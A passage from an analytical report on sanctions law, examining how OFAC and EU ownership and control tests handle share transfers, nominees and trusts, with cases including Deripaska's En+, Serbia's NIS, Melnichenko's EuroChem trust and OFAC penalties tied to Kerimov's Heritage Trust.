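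Sohn's more original complaint was that OFAC did not add VTB's stake in En+ to Deripaska's, even though VTB was already under US sanctions and the two stakes together exceeded half of the company. OFAC did not combine them because VTB faced only restrictions on raising capital and was not blocked. Sohn proposed a "Deripaska Rule" that would aggregate owners under different kinds of sanctions. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2019), likewise thought that the transfer had little effect on the companies' ties to the Russian government.

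This criticism is fair if the purpose was to pressure the Russian state, as Nephew thought it should be. Treasury told Congress that it had listed the companies for a narrower purpose, to reduce Deripaska's ownership and "sever his control". The agreement served that purpose much better, because even a state bank's shares gave the state no extra votes once an independent trustee voted them.

Nephew's strongest objection was about enforcement. OFAC had reserved the right to put the companies back on the list, but it had postponed the original sanctions for nearly nine months because of the damage to aluminium markets. Relisting Rusal would do the same damage again, so Deripaska might doubt that OFAC would do it. Treasury's letter gave a partial answer, which was that it could sanction an individual, such as a supposedly independent director who took instructions from Deripaska, without sanctioning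 the company. This threat is much more credible because it would not close any smelters. But OFAC would have to find out about the instructions, which board minutes are unlikely to record.

It is hard to know whether OFAC could have obtained a larger reduction in Deripaska's stake. The German Marshall Fund's analysis calls the outcome "something of a draw" and describes the negotiations as a "game of chicken" in which Deripaska could threaten to let the companies fail. A larger sale would also have needed buyers willing to have him as a partner.

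### En+ after the agreement

The limits on Deripaska have lasted, at least formally. TASS's report on En+'s 2025 results still gives his stake as 44.95 percent and the cap on his votes as 35 percent. En+ is now a Russian company, a change the agreement allowed if the new board voted for it and the company gave certifications to OFAC.

In February 2020 a subsidiary of En+ bought VTB's 21.37 percent stake in En+. Two years later, OFAC blocked VTB after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If VTB had still owned the shares, aggregation would have put blocked ownership of En+ at about 66 percent, and En+ would immediately have been blocked again.

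In October 2023 the subsidiary transferred the shares to a Russian special-purpose company that En+ Group describes as unaffiliated. An independent trustee votes two thirds of the shares, and the chairman of En+ votes the rest as the board directs.

The accounts treat the block differently. En+ Group's *Consolidated Report 2025* calculates 2024 earnings per share on about 502 million shares, out of a full share capital of about 639 million. The difference is exactly the 21.37 percent block. Deripaska's roughly 287 million shares are 44.95 percent of the full capital but 57 percent of the shares that the accounts count. If the accounts reflect who really bears the company's gains and losses, his economic interest has been above half for years.

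This does not give him back his votes, because someone else still votes the block. But it shows how a company can change what a percentage means by buying its own shares.

A listed owner can use a share buyback to fall below the 50 percent ownership threshold and still hold a majority of the votes. Suppose he has 60 of a company's 100 shares and sells 12 of them to the company. He now holds 48 percent of the issued shares. But a company normally cannot vote its own shares, so he casts 48 of the remaining 88 votes, or about 55 percent.

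Viktor Vekselberg, whom OFAC listed on the same day as Deripaska, reduced his majority stake in the Swiss engineering company Sulzer to just under half by selling shares back to the company. OFAC agreed to the transaction, and Sulzer could resume normal business within days. A buyback like this transfers power to outsiders only if the company resells the shares or someone independent votes them in the meantime.

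Venezuela's state oil company made a deeper cut in 2020 to its stake in Nynas, a Swedish maker of bitumen and specialist oils. It transferred most of the stake to a foundation, which left it far below half, and OFAC then confirmed that Nynas was no longer blocked. The size of the cut matters because a shareholder just under half needs only a few allies to form a majority, while one with a small minority has to persuade a large part of the other owners.

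### NIS and transfers within a group

The Serbian oil company NIS, which runs the country's only oil refinery, shows what a cut below 50 percent achieves when the shares stay within the same corporate group. In January 2025, Gazprom Neft, the oil arm of the Russian gas company Gazprom, owned exactly 50 percent of NIS, according to OSW's *US sanctions targeting Russian energy assets in Serbia* (2025). Gazprom itself owned another 6.15 percent, and the Serbian government owned 29.87 percent.

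OFAC listed Gazprom Neft on 10 January 2025. It also listed NIS by name because Gazprom Neft controlled the company (IENE, *U.S. Sanctions Serbia's Sole Refiner NIS*, 2025). The Russian owner had 45 days to exit the company.

On 26 February, the day before the sanctions were due to start, Gazprom Neft transferred 5.15 percent of NIS to Gazprom, according to Interfax's *Gazprom Neft transfers 5.15% of shares in Serbian NIS to Gazprom* (2025). Reuters' *Gazprom Neft Shifts NIS Stake to Gazprom Amid U.S. Sanctions Pressure* describes the transfer as an attempt to ward off the sanctions.

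| Owner | Before 26 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Neft | 50% | 44.85% |
| Gazprom | 6.15% | 11.3% |
| Both together | 56.15% | 56.15% |

OFAC had not blocked Gazprom, so only Gazprom Neft's stake counted under the automatic rule, and that stake was now below the threshold. If NIS had not been on the sanctions list itself, the transfer might have freed it from blocking. Control of the company would not have changed, since Gazprom is Gazprom Neft's parent and the two together still held a majority.

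But OFAC had listed NIS itself, and a named company stays blocked until OFAC removes it, whatever happens to its shares. Serbia's president at the time, Aleksandar Vučić, understood the American demand to be the "complete removal of Russian interests", according to bne IntelliNews' *Serbia plans to buy out Russian stake in NIS following US sanctions*. OFAC had let Deripaska keep 44.95 percent of En+, almost exactly the share that Gazprom Neft kept in NIS, but in the En+ case it also supervised votes, directors and dividends.

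The group moved the shares again on 19 September 2025, when Gazprom transferred all but one share of its 11.3 percent stake to a company called Intelligence without payment, according to Interfax's *Ownership of 11.3% stake in Serbia's NIS transferred* (2025). Gazprom Capital, which holds the group's financial investments, manages Intelligence. An independent buyer would have had to pay for the shares, so the free transfer is evidence that control had changed little. OFAC let the sanctions take effect on 9 October.

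Only a sale to an outsider has brought NIS closer to leaving the list. In January 2026 the Hungarian oil company MOL signed preliminary terms to buy the whole Russian stake, according to OSW (2026). Abu Dhabi's state oil company was to join as a minority shareholder. Meanwhile, NIS has operated under short-term licences from OFAC. IENE's *U.S. Extends Operating Licence of Serbia's NIS Through Feb 20* (2026) reported that a January 2026 licence prohibited transactions that involved the US financial system or benefited any blocked company other than NIS.

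The sale was still not complete at the beginning of December 2026. A Serbian minister said on 21 October that MOL had signed a purchase contract, but two weeks later Hungary's foreign minister still expected the agreement to become official by 11 December, according to The Insider's *U.S. allows Hungary’s MOL to prepare for purchase of Russian stake* (2026). OFAC has licensed MOL to prepare for the purchase until 28 February 2027. MOL needs a separate licence to complete it, so OFAC can examine the final terms before the shares change hands.

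NIS's own operating licence expires on 11 December, and on 3 December the company announced that it had applied for another. OFAC has extended the licence more than twenty times, mostly for 30 days, according to *НИС затражио нову посебну лиценцу Министарства финансија САД* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија. For nearly two years, OFAC has threatened to cut off a refinery that Serbia depends on and has mostly put off doing so, much as it did with Rusal. The short licences at least keep pressure on the owner to sell, which a permanent exemption would not.

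The planned sale also shows how an owner can secure influence without a majority. Serbia intends to buy another 5 percent of NIS, which would bring its stake to about 35 percent. Those shares will never decide an ordinary vote if MOL keeps a majority, so Serbia negotiated a contract with MOL that requires the refinery to run at its pre-sanctions capacity for at least ten years. The contract takes effect only if OFAC approves the sale and the sale goes ahead. It would give Serbia more say over the refinery's future than the votes of any minority stake could. A Russian seller could in principle ask for similar terms, and OFAC would have to read the contracts as well as the share register to find them.

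### Nayara and the other large shareholder

The Russian oil company Rosneft holds just under half of Nayara Energy, which owns a large refinery in India. Unlike Deripaska, Rosneft did not agree with a sanctions authority to limit its votes or directors. The European Union sanctioned Nayara by name in July 2025.

Rosneft's voting power is harder to determine than it would be in a company with thousands of small owners, because another investor group holds a block of about the same size. If the two are independent, Rosneft needs either that group's consent or more than half of the few remaining votes to win a vote. If they cooperate, Rosneft may have as much influence as a majority owner. Its percentage is the same in both cases, so finding out which is true requires examining the shareholders' agreement and how the other group financed its purchase.

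The EU listed Nayara itself, so it did not have to rely on its 50 percent threshold. Every bank and supplier could find Nayara's name on the list and did not have to investigate Rosneft's influence. The listing also hurts the other shareholders, including any who have no connection with Russia. They cannot end the sanctions on the company by outvoting Rosneft, and they may be unable to make Rosneft sell its stake.

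### Real and cosmetic reductions

A regulator can start by adding up the votes of everyone the seller can direct, before and after the transfer. At NIS the total was 56.15 percent both times, so the transfer did not reduce the seller's control. At En+ the total fell from at least 70 percent to 35 percent, provided that the trustees are independent. The method also works for a transfer to a relative who votes as the seller directs, but the regulator first has to find out that the relative does so.

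Control also depends on whether anyone else has both the votes and a reason to resist the former majority owner. A buyer who paid full price for 51 percent has both, since the buyer would bear more than half the loss if the company sold to the former owner too cheaply. Small shareholders also have a reason to resist, but they seldom have enough votes because most of them do not vote. A trustee can vote the shares but has no money at stake, so it may have little reason to resist.

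A buyer that uses its own money may still share the seller's interests. Glencore stood to lose from any decision that reduced the value of its En+ shares, but Sohn pointed out that it was also one of Rusal's largest customers. It might have supported Deripaska in return for a good supply contract, so OFAC was right to insist on independent directors as well as new shareholders.

A reduction is also cosmetic if the seller can undo it. An option to buy back the shares, a loan that the buyer cannot repay or a right to replace the board would let him recover control. The En+ agreement prohibits such arrangements and permanently caps the reduced stake at 44.95 percent. In an ordinary private sale, people outside the deal might never see the terms.

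Control should be assessed separately from financial benefit. Deripaska lost much of his control of En+ but kept a large claim on its future value, which he may be able to realize if OFAC ever removes him from the sanctions list. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop him directing an aluminium company, but a poor result if the aim is to reduce his wealth.

The supervision at En+ took eight months to negotiate and has required monthly reports ever since. OFAC could justify that for a company whose closure would have disrupted the world's aluminium supply, but it cannot do the same for thousands of trading firms. A rule for those firms has to rely on facts an outsider can check. The most useful addition to an ownership percentage would be the size and independence of the largest other shareholder, since a 49 percent owner has nearly all the voting power when the other shares are spread among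 many small holders, but none when one independent shareholder holds a majority.

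## Whether layered holdings and nominee owners can be detected

A regulator cannot judge whether a company's other shareholders would resist a listed owner until it knows who they are and whom they act for. A listed owner can hide both facts by putting companies, trusts, relatives or employees between himself and the business. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) calls a transfer a sham if a blocked person gives up property "on paper only" and keeps his interest in it. Property transferred this way stays blocked, so a company can remain blocked even though no blocked person appears among its registered owners.

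### How owners disappear from the share register

A sanctioned owner can hide a stake by dividing it among associates. Suppose a sanctioned man owns 80 percent of a trading company and transfers 20 percent to each of four friends who are not on any sanctions list. The registered stake of blocked persons falls from 80 percent to zero, and aggregation does not detect his interest because it adds up only the stakes of blocked owners. If the friends are his nominees, the company is still blocked, but a bank reading the share register will see four unrelated names. In FAQ 402, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Issues Guidance on “Sham Transactions” and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), OFAC therefore tells firms to check that a sale "in fact occurred" before they treat a company as no longer blocked.

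Holding companies in several countries create a different problem, because the bank needs a reliable record from each of them. If the bank has a 90 percent chance of identifying the true owner at each level, and the chances are independent, it will correctly trace a chain of five companies about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5) and a chain of ten about 35 percent of the time. In practice the chances may be linked, since one law firm or family office can run the whole chain. That helps an investigator who obtains its files, but not a bank that has to ask for each document.

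Relatives can hold property too. OFAC describes an oligarch who transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it, and a drug trafficker who funded a bank account in his wife's name. In another OFAC example, a sanctioned company reappeared under a new name with new nominal owners and carried on the same business.

Trusts are harder to fit into any ownership test because the trustee holds legal title to the property but manages it for the beneficiaries. Some trusts also have a protector, who may be able to veto the trustee's decisions or replace the trustee. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides what a beneficiary receives, so the beneficiary can argue that he owns nothing. But if the protector is the beneficiary's friend or employee, the trustee has a good reason to do what the beneficiary wants.

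Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, used foundations in a similar way. He transferred a Cypriot company, Sentimare Enterprises, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four minor children as its only beneficiary. A bank that checked only registered ownership would have found no stake held by Potanin. The United States listed him in December 2022, and in June 2024 it listed Sentimare and the foundations because he controlled them. OFAC had already concluded that he kept an interest in the foundations and had stopped their money from moving through US banks.

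OFAC lists seven kinds of warning sign and treats none of them as decisive. An outsider can often see that shares went to a relative, that the transfer happened close to the date of a sanctions listing, or that the structure is needlessly complex. It is much harder to find out what the new owner paid or whether the previous owner still gives orders, and these facts are the best evidence of whether the transfer was real.

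### Kerimov's Heritage Trust

OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov on 6 April 2018, the same day as Oleg Deripaska. By then much of Kerimov's American wealth was in the Heritage Trust in Delaware. The trust was set up in July 2017 to hold and manage his US assets, according to a Treasury statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022).

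Before Kerimov was listed, two foreign entities he controlled brought the trust's money into the US financial system. RFE/RL's *U.S. Blocks More Than $1 Billion In Trust Fund* describes the channels as shell companies and foundations in Europe. According to OFAC, Kerimov and his proxies then used layers of US and foreign shell companies to hold title to the assets and carry out transactions. The U.S. Treasury Department (2022) also found that he used a network of relatives. One of them, his nephew Ruslan Gadzhiyev, was a beneficiary of the trust (Willkie, *OFAC blocks Delaware-based trust to prevent access by Russian oligarch*, 2022).

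OFAC blocked the trust on 30 June 2022, when it held more than $1 billion. It did not need to calculate a percentage, since a trust has no shares. It notified the trust that Kerimov had a property interest in its assets, which was enough. (OFAC later penalised American firms that had managed his money.)

The delay of more than four years is discouraging because American investigators could reach much of this structure. The trust was in Delaware, some of the shell companies were American, and US firms handled the investments. OFAC has much less power over a trust in a country that does not cooperate with it. The trust's timing was also not an obvious warning, because it was nine months old when OFAC listed Kerimov, and OFAC's example of a suspicious transfer is one made immediately before or after a listing.

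### Melnichenko's transfer to his wife

Andrey Melnichenko founded EuroChem, one of the world's largest fertiliser groups. The EU put him on its sanctions list on 9 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At about the same time, he gave up his place as sole beneficiary of the trust at the top of the group, and his wife Aleksandra automatically replaced him.

A EuroChem company building a plant in Russia later demanded about €212 million from two European banks under guarantees for the project. The banks refused to pay because of EU sanctions, so the High Court in England had to decide who owned the company. Mr Justice Bright's judgment in *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 v Société Générale S.A* (2025) sets out the whole chain of ownership.

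| Company or trust | Who stands above it |
|---|---|
| EuroChem North-West-2, Russia | MCC EuroChem, Russia (100%) |
| MCC EuroChem | EuroChem Group, Switzerland (100%) |
| EuroChem Group | AIM Capital, Cyprus (100%) |
| AIM Capital | Linea, Cyprus (99.38%); Aleksandra Melnichenko (the rest) |
| Linea | Firstline Trust (75.1%); Aleksandra Melnichenko (24.9%) |
| Firstline Trust | Trustee: Linetrust PTC, Cyprus. Protector: Andrei Fokin. Sole beneficiary: Aleksandra Melnichenko |
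| Linetrust PTC | Lineboro Trust, which has a Cypriot company as its trustee |

Ownership is easy to calculate once someone has the documents, because one owner holds a large majority at every level up to the trust. The only difficult question is whether the trust's 75.1 percent of Linea belongs to anyone else. Aleksandra's direct 24.9 percent would not reach the threshold by itself.

The deed that removed Melnichenko from the trust was dated 8 March 2022, the day before his listing, when he was on Mount Kilimanjaro. The first document in evidence that mentions the deed is an email of 10 March, and the metadata of the attached copy also shows 10 March. The witness to his signature also witnessed a deed that Aleksandra and Fokin signed nine days later, when both were in the United Arab Emirates. EuroChem called neither Melnichenko nor the witness to give evidence, and did not produce the message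 in which the deed was first sent to Cyprus. Bright concluded that someone had probably created the deed on 9 or 10 March and backdated it.

The deed had taken effect either way, so its date did not settle who owned the company. But Bright treated the backdating as an attempt to evade sanctions, and thought it relevant that none of the people around Melnichenko had objected.

Bright had stronger evidence that Aleksandra was her husband's proxy. She told a director of the trustee company that she took no interest in the business and left it to Fokin, who had run Melnichenko's family office. The trust had no protector while Melnichenko was its beneficiary. Aleksandra became protector when he stopped being the beneficiary, then resigned within days and appointed Fokin. In April 2023, after the EU had sanctioned her too, she wrote that she wanted to give up her rights and restore the earlier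 arrangement. Nobody acted on the letter, and Bright inferred that doing so would have made the purpose of the original switch obvious.

Emails from before the listing showed how much power Melnichenko had while he was formally a non-executive director. Managers called him "the Shareholder", and one joked that the budget must have improved because Melnichenko had sent only 50 questions about it instead of 69. On 7 March 2022, the day before the date on the deed, he called a set of calculations "gibberish" and had his managers redo them.

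Bright concluded that Melnichenko still ultimately owned the company. According to Fountain Court's *Commercial Court dismisses c. €212 million claim in a significant judgment* (2025), he held that the beneficiary of a discretionary trust counts as the owner of its assets under EU sanctions, and that this was not a true discretionary trust anyway because Melnichenko had kept so much control. The second reason matters for the choice between ownership and control tests because the judge had to examine who controlled the assets to decide who owned them.

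Even after a twelve-day trial, Bright could not establish everything about Melnichenko's role in EuroChem. Its Swiss parent and EU subsidiaries had adopted a firewall, backed by outside audits and written commitments from managers, and Bright thought this probably kept Melnichenko out of their affairs from about 2023. The firewall did not cover the companies in Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Bright heard no direct evidence about Melnichenko's role in Russia and called his later involvement "much more opaque". EuroChem also produced some important documents only after the hearing ended, too late for the banks to question witnesses about them.

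A bank making a routine check in April 2022 would not have had the emails. It might have seen a deed dated before the listing and a beneficiary who was not on any list. The EU listed the beneficiary, Aleksandra, on 3 June. From then on, a bank no longer had to decide whether she was her husband's proxy before freezing the trust's assets, because she was listed herself.

### What the EU courts accept as evidence

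Melnichenko also challenged his own listing, but the EU General Court dismissed his case on 17 December 2025 in *Andrey Melnichenko v Council of the European Union*. The court held that the transfer did not change his situation in any relevant way because his wife was not an independent third party. It also relied on an April 2023 interview in which he said he had asked the trustees to return to the earlier arrangement. In January 2025, the court had rejected a challenge to his first listings, according to eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on EU's Restrictive Measures against Russia*.

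These rulings are weaker evidence about the companies than they first appear. The EU Council had to show only that Melnichenko was a leading businessman operating in Russia, and it could use press articles because it has no power to investigate there. The court said that naming EuroChem in the reasons for his listing did not freeze the company's money. National authorities, and in some cases the businesses dealing with EuroChem, still had to establish that he owned or controlled it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU court signals limits of sanction reach in EuroChem case*, the court also said in an order of 29 October that the listing had not itself frozen the Firstline Trust's assets.

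Listing relatives avoids much of this work, but it can punish people for a family tie. In *Aleksandra Melnichenko v Council of the European Union* (EU General Court, 2025), Melnichenko argued that the EU's rule on family members who benefit from leading businesspeople treats any gift within a family as evasion. In February 2025, the court had already dismissed her challenge to her earlier listings.

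Other cases suggest that the court does look at the relationship. The Russian steel magnate Alexei Mordashov transferred more than $1.6 billion to his former wife. She argued that the marriage was over, but the court thought the size of the transfer showed how much he trusted her, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Court Upholds Close Family Member Sanctions Listing Criteria* (2024). The court also noted that they shared a surname and four children. Agence Europe's *Appeals by three members of Pumpyanskiy family upheld by General Court* reports that the wife of another businessman, Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, won her case because she had separated from him and could live on the proceeds of her own shares. Financial independence is a more useful sign than divorce, because a couple can arrange a divorce on paper as easily as a share transfer.

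The EU's Court of Justice ruled three times in 2026 on how to prove ownership or control of a company or trust. The first ruling concerned EM System, a Lithuanian company in which a sanctioned Belarusian held exactly 50 percent. Such a stake creates a presumption of control that the company can rebut, according to Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026). This is a sensible way to combine the ownership and control tests, because a bank can act on the percentage and leave the company to disprove control.

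The second ruling, in May, covered three Italian cases about trusts. In one, a Bermuda trust with a Swiss trustee held a Bermuda company that controlled several others, according to PwC Deutschland's *ECJ* (2026). The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) describes trusts whose terms prohibited any transfer to sanctioned people and any control by them. Italian authorities had nevertheless frozen a company and a yacht because they thought the assets still belonged to the beneficiary in practice.

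Reuters' *EU can freeze Russian assets held by trusts, court rules* (2026) reports that, under the ruling, control includes "all forms of power or influence exercised over assets", even without a legal link, and that authorities may infer it from the circumstances or from "needlessly complex legal structures". A clause prohibiting control is therefore not enough to protect a trust. Complexity is weaker evidence, since rich families also use layered trusts for tax, inheritance and privacy, and many set them up long before sanctions were a concern.

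In September the Court of Justice of the EU set limits on inferring control. Lithuania had frozen the funds of Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity importer, because of its links to sanctioned people. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-147/25* (2026) requires "objective and sufficiently solid evidence" of control and holds that the autocratic nature of Russia's government is not enough to prove that its president controls a company. This is much narrower than Sir Julian Flaux's suggestion in *Mints* that Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia.

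A German case shows how an authority can fail to meet that standard. Media reports had long linked the superyacht Dilbar to the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, but a trust called The Sister Trust formally owns it. In June 2026 a Frankfurt court found too little evidence that Usmanov had influence over the trust and ruled that EU sanctions no longer applied to the yacht, according to The Moscow Times' *German Court Rules EU Sanctions No Longer Apply to Superyacht* (2026). The government could still appeal. Usmanov may have no influence over the trust, or officials may simply have been unable to document it. The banks in the EuroChem case had emails, witnesses and the trust's deeds, and an authority without such material may lose even if its suspicion is correct.

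### The Rotenbergs' shell companies

Shell companies and an adviser in Moscow concealed Arkady and Boris Rotenberg's role in art purchases that the US Senate investigated. The companies paid for the art, and the adviser dealt with the sellers. IELR Blog's *The Senate Investigations Committee Issues Report on Russian Oligarchs Laundering Money* (2020) reports that three shell companies were behind the purchases. To trace a purchase to a Rotenberg, an auction house would have had to ask the adviser who his client was, then ask who owned the company that paid.

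Art dealers had little legal reason to ask about ownership. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the art trade did not have the anti-money-laundering duties that apply to banks. The sanctions applied to art dealers as much as to anyone else, but a dealer who never asks about ownership cannot apply an ownership rule. A control test would not have worked any better, since the dealers did not know whom to test.

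The investigators succeeded because they had far more information than any one seller. They examined the major auction houses, private New York dealers and seven financial institutions. According to ICIJ's *Artful dodgers*, they also drew heavily on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. The purchases took place in 2014, but the report came out in July 2020, after the sellers had been paid and the paintings were gone.

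Uncovering the ownership structures in these three cases took an OFAC investigation for Kerimov, a trial for Melnichenko, and a leak combined with a congressional inquiry for the Rotenbergs. A bank has none of these when it opens an account. The cases cannot show how often concealment works, because the public learns only about structures that somebody uncovered.

### Anonymous companies and ownership data

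The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger can get a company with no traceable owner. They posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation agents around the world to ask for one. Many agents who replied were willing to help without proper proof of identity. These replies don't prove that the agents would have formed the companies, since some might have asked for documents first.

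Still, even a few careless agents are a problem, because a customer needs only one. If one agent in ten were careless, a customer who contacted twenty at random would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Raising average compliance therefore helps less than one might expect, unless the authorities can also shut down the worst agents.

Ownership data could reveal some evasion as a pattern across many owners. If owners cut their stakes to avoid the 50 percent rule, the number of listed people with 45 to 49.9 percent of a company should rise around the date of their listing, and the number with 50 to 55 percent should fall. A researcher would need to compare listed owners with similar unlisted ones, because 49 percent stakes also have innocent causes. Some countries cap foreign ownership at that level, and joint-venture partners often want one side to have a clear majority.

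Such a test would detect only owners who keep a stake in their own names. Melnichenko went from sole beneficiary to holding nothing, rather than from 51 percent to 49, so he would not appear in the cluster. A sudden change of owner just before or after a listing would be a better signal for cases like his, but it would also flag people who sold their shares honestly because they expected sanctions.

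### Ownership registers in 2026

Governments have tried to make beneficial owners easier to find by requiring companies to report them, but access to this information has become more restricted in the EU and the United States.

In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that had opened national ownership registers to the general public. Authorities kept their access, as did banks checking their customers. A 2024 EU law requires member states to also give access to others with a legitimate interest, including journalists who investigate money laundering. Limiting access protects owners from people who are merely curious, but makes it harder for a supplier or an art dealer to check a customer.

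The United States began collecting ownership reports from companies in 2024, in a database that was never open to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. American shell companies like those around the Heritage Trust therefore don't have to file these reports. US banks still have to ask many business customers about their owners, but they have lost a government record to check the answers against.

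Britain has kept its register of company owners public. UK companies must name anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The last category resembles a control test, but it relies on the company to disclose that person. In November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and these owners to verify their identities. This makes it harder to invent an owner, but it doesn't reveal when a real person holds shares for someone else.

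Even an accurate register can omit the person behind the named owner. In October 2022 the shareholder register of EuroChem's Swiss parent named Aleksandra Melnichenko as beneficial owner. She was the trust's beneficiary, so a public register with verified identities could have contained the same entry and still omitted the man Bright found behind her.

### Which limits affect both tests

A control test can cover some arrangements that a percentage test misses, but only if investigators can find the facts.

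| Arrangement | Percentage test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| A nominee secretly holds the shares | Works only if someone proves the arrangement | Works only if someone proves the arrangement |
| One company in the chain has no reliable records | The search for the owner stops | The search stops, unless other evidence shows who gives orders |
| A father really gives his shares to his children but still runs the company | Does not cover the company | Covers it if evidence shows that he directs it |
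| Unlisted allies buy shares with their own money and follow the listed person's wishes | Does not cover the company | Covers it if evidence shows that they follow his wishes |

Nominees weaken percentage tests and control tests about equally. Under a percentage test, an investigator must prove that the registered owner holds the shares for someone else. The best evidence is often that the registered owner takes orders from that person, which also shows who directs the company for the purposes of a control test.

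The control test has an advantage when the transfer is genuine but the old owner keeps his power. OFAC could list Potanin's foundations because he controlled them, without having to prove that his children's rights were fictitious.

The headquarters test for AI chips has a similar weakness if suppliers identify the ultimate parent by tracing shareholdings. If a Chinese company had a nominee in Singapore hold its shares in a data-centre customer, the supplier would find no Chinese parent. To detect the nominee, the supplier would need evidence from outside the share register, such as the source of the customer's money.

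Past ownership is often easier to establish than present control. EuroChem's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 named Melnichenko as the group's beneficiary, because he had no reason to hide it then. OFAC recommends that firms check for its warning signs when they learn that a blocked person previously had an interest in the property. A bank could use a register of every former owner, with the date and price of each transfer, to see when to make that check. The register would help with both tests, but not against someone like Kerimov, who had put his assets behind a trust and shell companies before OFAC listed him.

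## Whether enforcement has caught up with sham transfers

OFAC froze Suleiman Kerimov's Heritage Trust without showing that he had a 50 percent ownership stake. It relied on the broader prohibition behind the 50 percent rule, which is that US persons may not deal in property in which a blocked person has an interest. A blocked person who transfers his shares but keeps the benefit of them still has an interest in them, so they stay blocked. In 2025 OFAC began penalising professionals who had managed such property, even though they had obtained legal advice that it was not blocked.

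### Why a sham transfer changes nothing

OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) define an interest in property as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". They list dozens of kinds of property, including shares, options, contracts and powers of attorney. If a friend privately promises to hold shares for a listed person or to return them later, that person has an interest in the shares, whatever the share register shows.

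The same regulations include the 50 percent rule as one way to establish an interest. If blocked persons own half or more of a company, they have an interest in everything it owns. But a person who owns less than half may still have an interest in some of the company's property.

Suppose a listed man openly owns 40 percent of a steelmaker. His shares are blocked, but the steelmaker's furnaces and bank accounts are not. If the steelmaker holds a yacht for him under a private agreement, the yacht is blocked too, but the steelmaker can still trade. The ownership rule determines whether the whole company is blocked, while the broader prohibition can apply to a single asset. The difference hardly matters for a shell company that owns only the yacht.

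The date of a transfer and the location of the property also matter. Once OFAC has listed someone, an unlicensed transfer of their property is void if the property is in the United States or a US person holds it, even if the buyer is independent and pays the full price. A transfer made before the listing counts only if the holder of the property, such as a bank, had written notice of it or had acknowledged it in writing before the listing. This protects against backdating, because a deed dated the day before a listing gives the new owner no rights against a US bank that first sees it a week later.

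Whether a transfer was a sham therefore matters most for deals made before a listing and for property abroad, because in both cases a genuine sale can end the listed person's interest.

Comsure's *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine* argues that the 50 percent rule applies to companies, while any interest a blocked person has in a trust blocks the whole trust. But the regulations define "entity" to include trusts, so the text does not exempt them from the rule. The rule is hard to apply to trusts in practice because they usually have no owners whose percentages can be added up.

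### GVA Capital

In 2016, GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, was raising money to invest in an American technology company. Its managers visited Kerimov twice at his estate in France, and he agreed to invest $20 million. The money came through Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership that later belonged to the Heritage Trust, according to OFAC (2025).

After OFAC listed Kerimov in April 2018, GVA asked lawyers about the investment. They advised that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it, but warned that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. OFAC considers their conclusion about Prosperity wrong. GVA ignored their warning and kept consulting Kerimov's nephew Nariman Gadzhiev, whom it knew to be his representative, about selling the investment.

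OFAC counted four violations. In December 2018 GVA signed an agreement that moved the investment from Prosperity to another company the trust owned. It then tried unsuccessfully to sell the investment in 2019 and 2020 and to distribute the underlying shares in 2021.

For the sanctions violations, OFAC imposed the legal maximum of twice the value of each transaction. The four transactions were worth $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million, or $107 million in total, so the penalty was $214 million. OFAC added $1,988,868 because GVA had failed for 28 months to comply fully with a subpoena. The firm had handed over about 173 documents and certified that its response was complete, then produced about 1,300 more after OFAC gave notice in 2023 that it intended to impose a penalty.

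OFAC imposed the maximum penalty in June 2025 because GVA's senior managers knew whose money they were managing. The investment had been worth as much as $436 million in April 2021, so their work preserved a very large gain for a blocked person. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* notes that the penalty notice is neither a settlement nor an admission of wrongdoing.

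### IPI Partners and the trust's lawyer

IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, ran a fund that built and rented out data centres. OFAC (2025) found that Definition Services, a British Virgin Islands company under the Heritage Trust, committed $50 million to the fund. It committed the second $25 million on 29 March 2018, eight days before Kerimov's listing.

IPI consulted sanctions lawyers, checked the names in the documents against OFAC's list, and obtained written statements that Kerimov had no connection with Definition. The lawyers concluded that IPI did not have to block the account because Kerimov did not formally own half of Definition. But IPI had not told them that one of its senior people had met Kerimov in Nice to discuss investments, or that this person knew Gadzhiev was Kerimov's representative. Over the next four years, IPI called for money from Definition 18 times, paid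 it profits 20 times, and collected fees 13 times. OFAC treated these as 51 apparent violations, and IPI agreed in December 2025 to pay $11,485,352.

A week later OFAC settled with an American lawyer who had been a fiduciary of a sanctioned oligarch's family trust, with power over its investments and payments. OFAC (2025) names neither the lawyer nor the oligarch, but Davis Polk treats all three cases as concerning a single US trust. After the listing, the lawyer consulted several law firms and commissioned an investigation, which concluded that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC believes this conclusion depended partly on the understanding that one of the oligarch's relatives had no real role in running the trust. The relative did have a real role, and OFAC decided that the lawyer should have known this from years of working with the family.

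| | GVA Capital | IPI Partners | The trust's lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions violations found or alleged | 4 | 51 | 122 |
| Starting figure under OFAC's guidelines | $215,988,868 | $14,356,690 | $6,245,136 |
| Penalty or settlement | $215,988,868 | $11,485,352 | $1,092,000 |
| Share of the starting figure | 100% | 80% | 17% |

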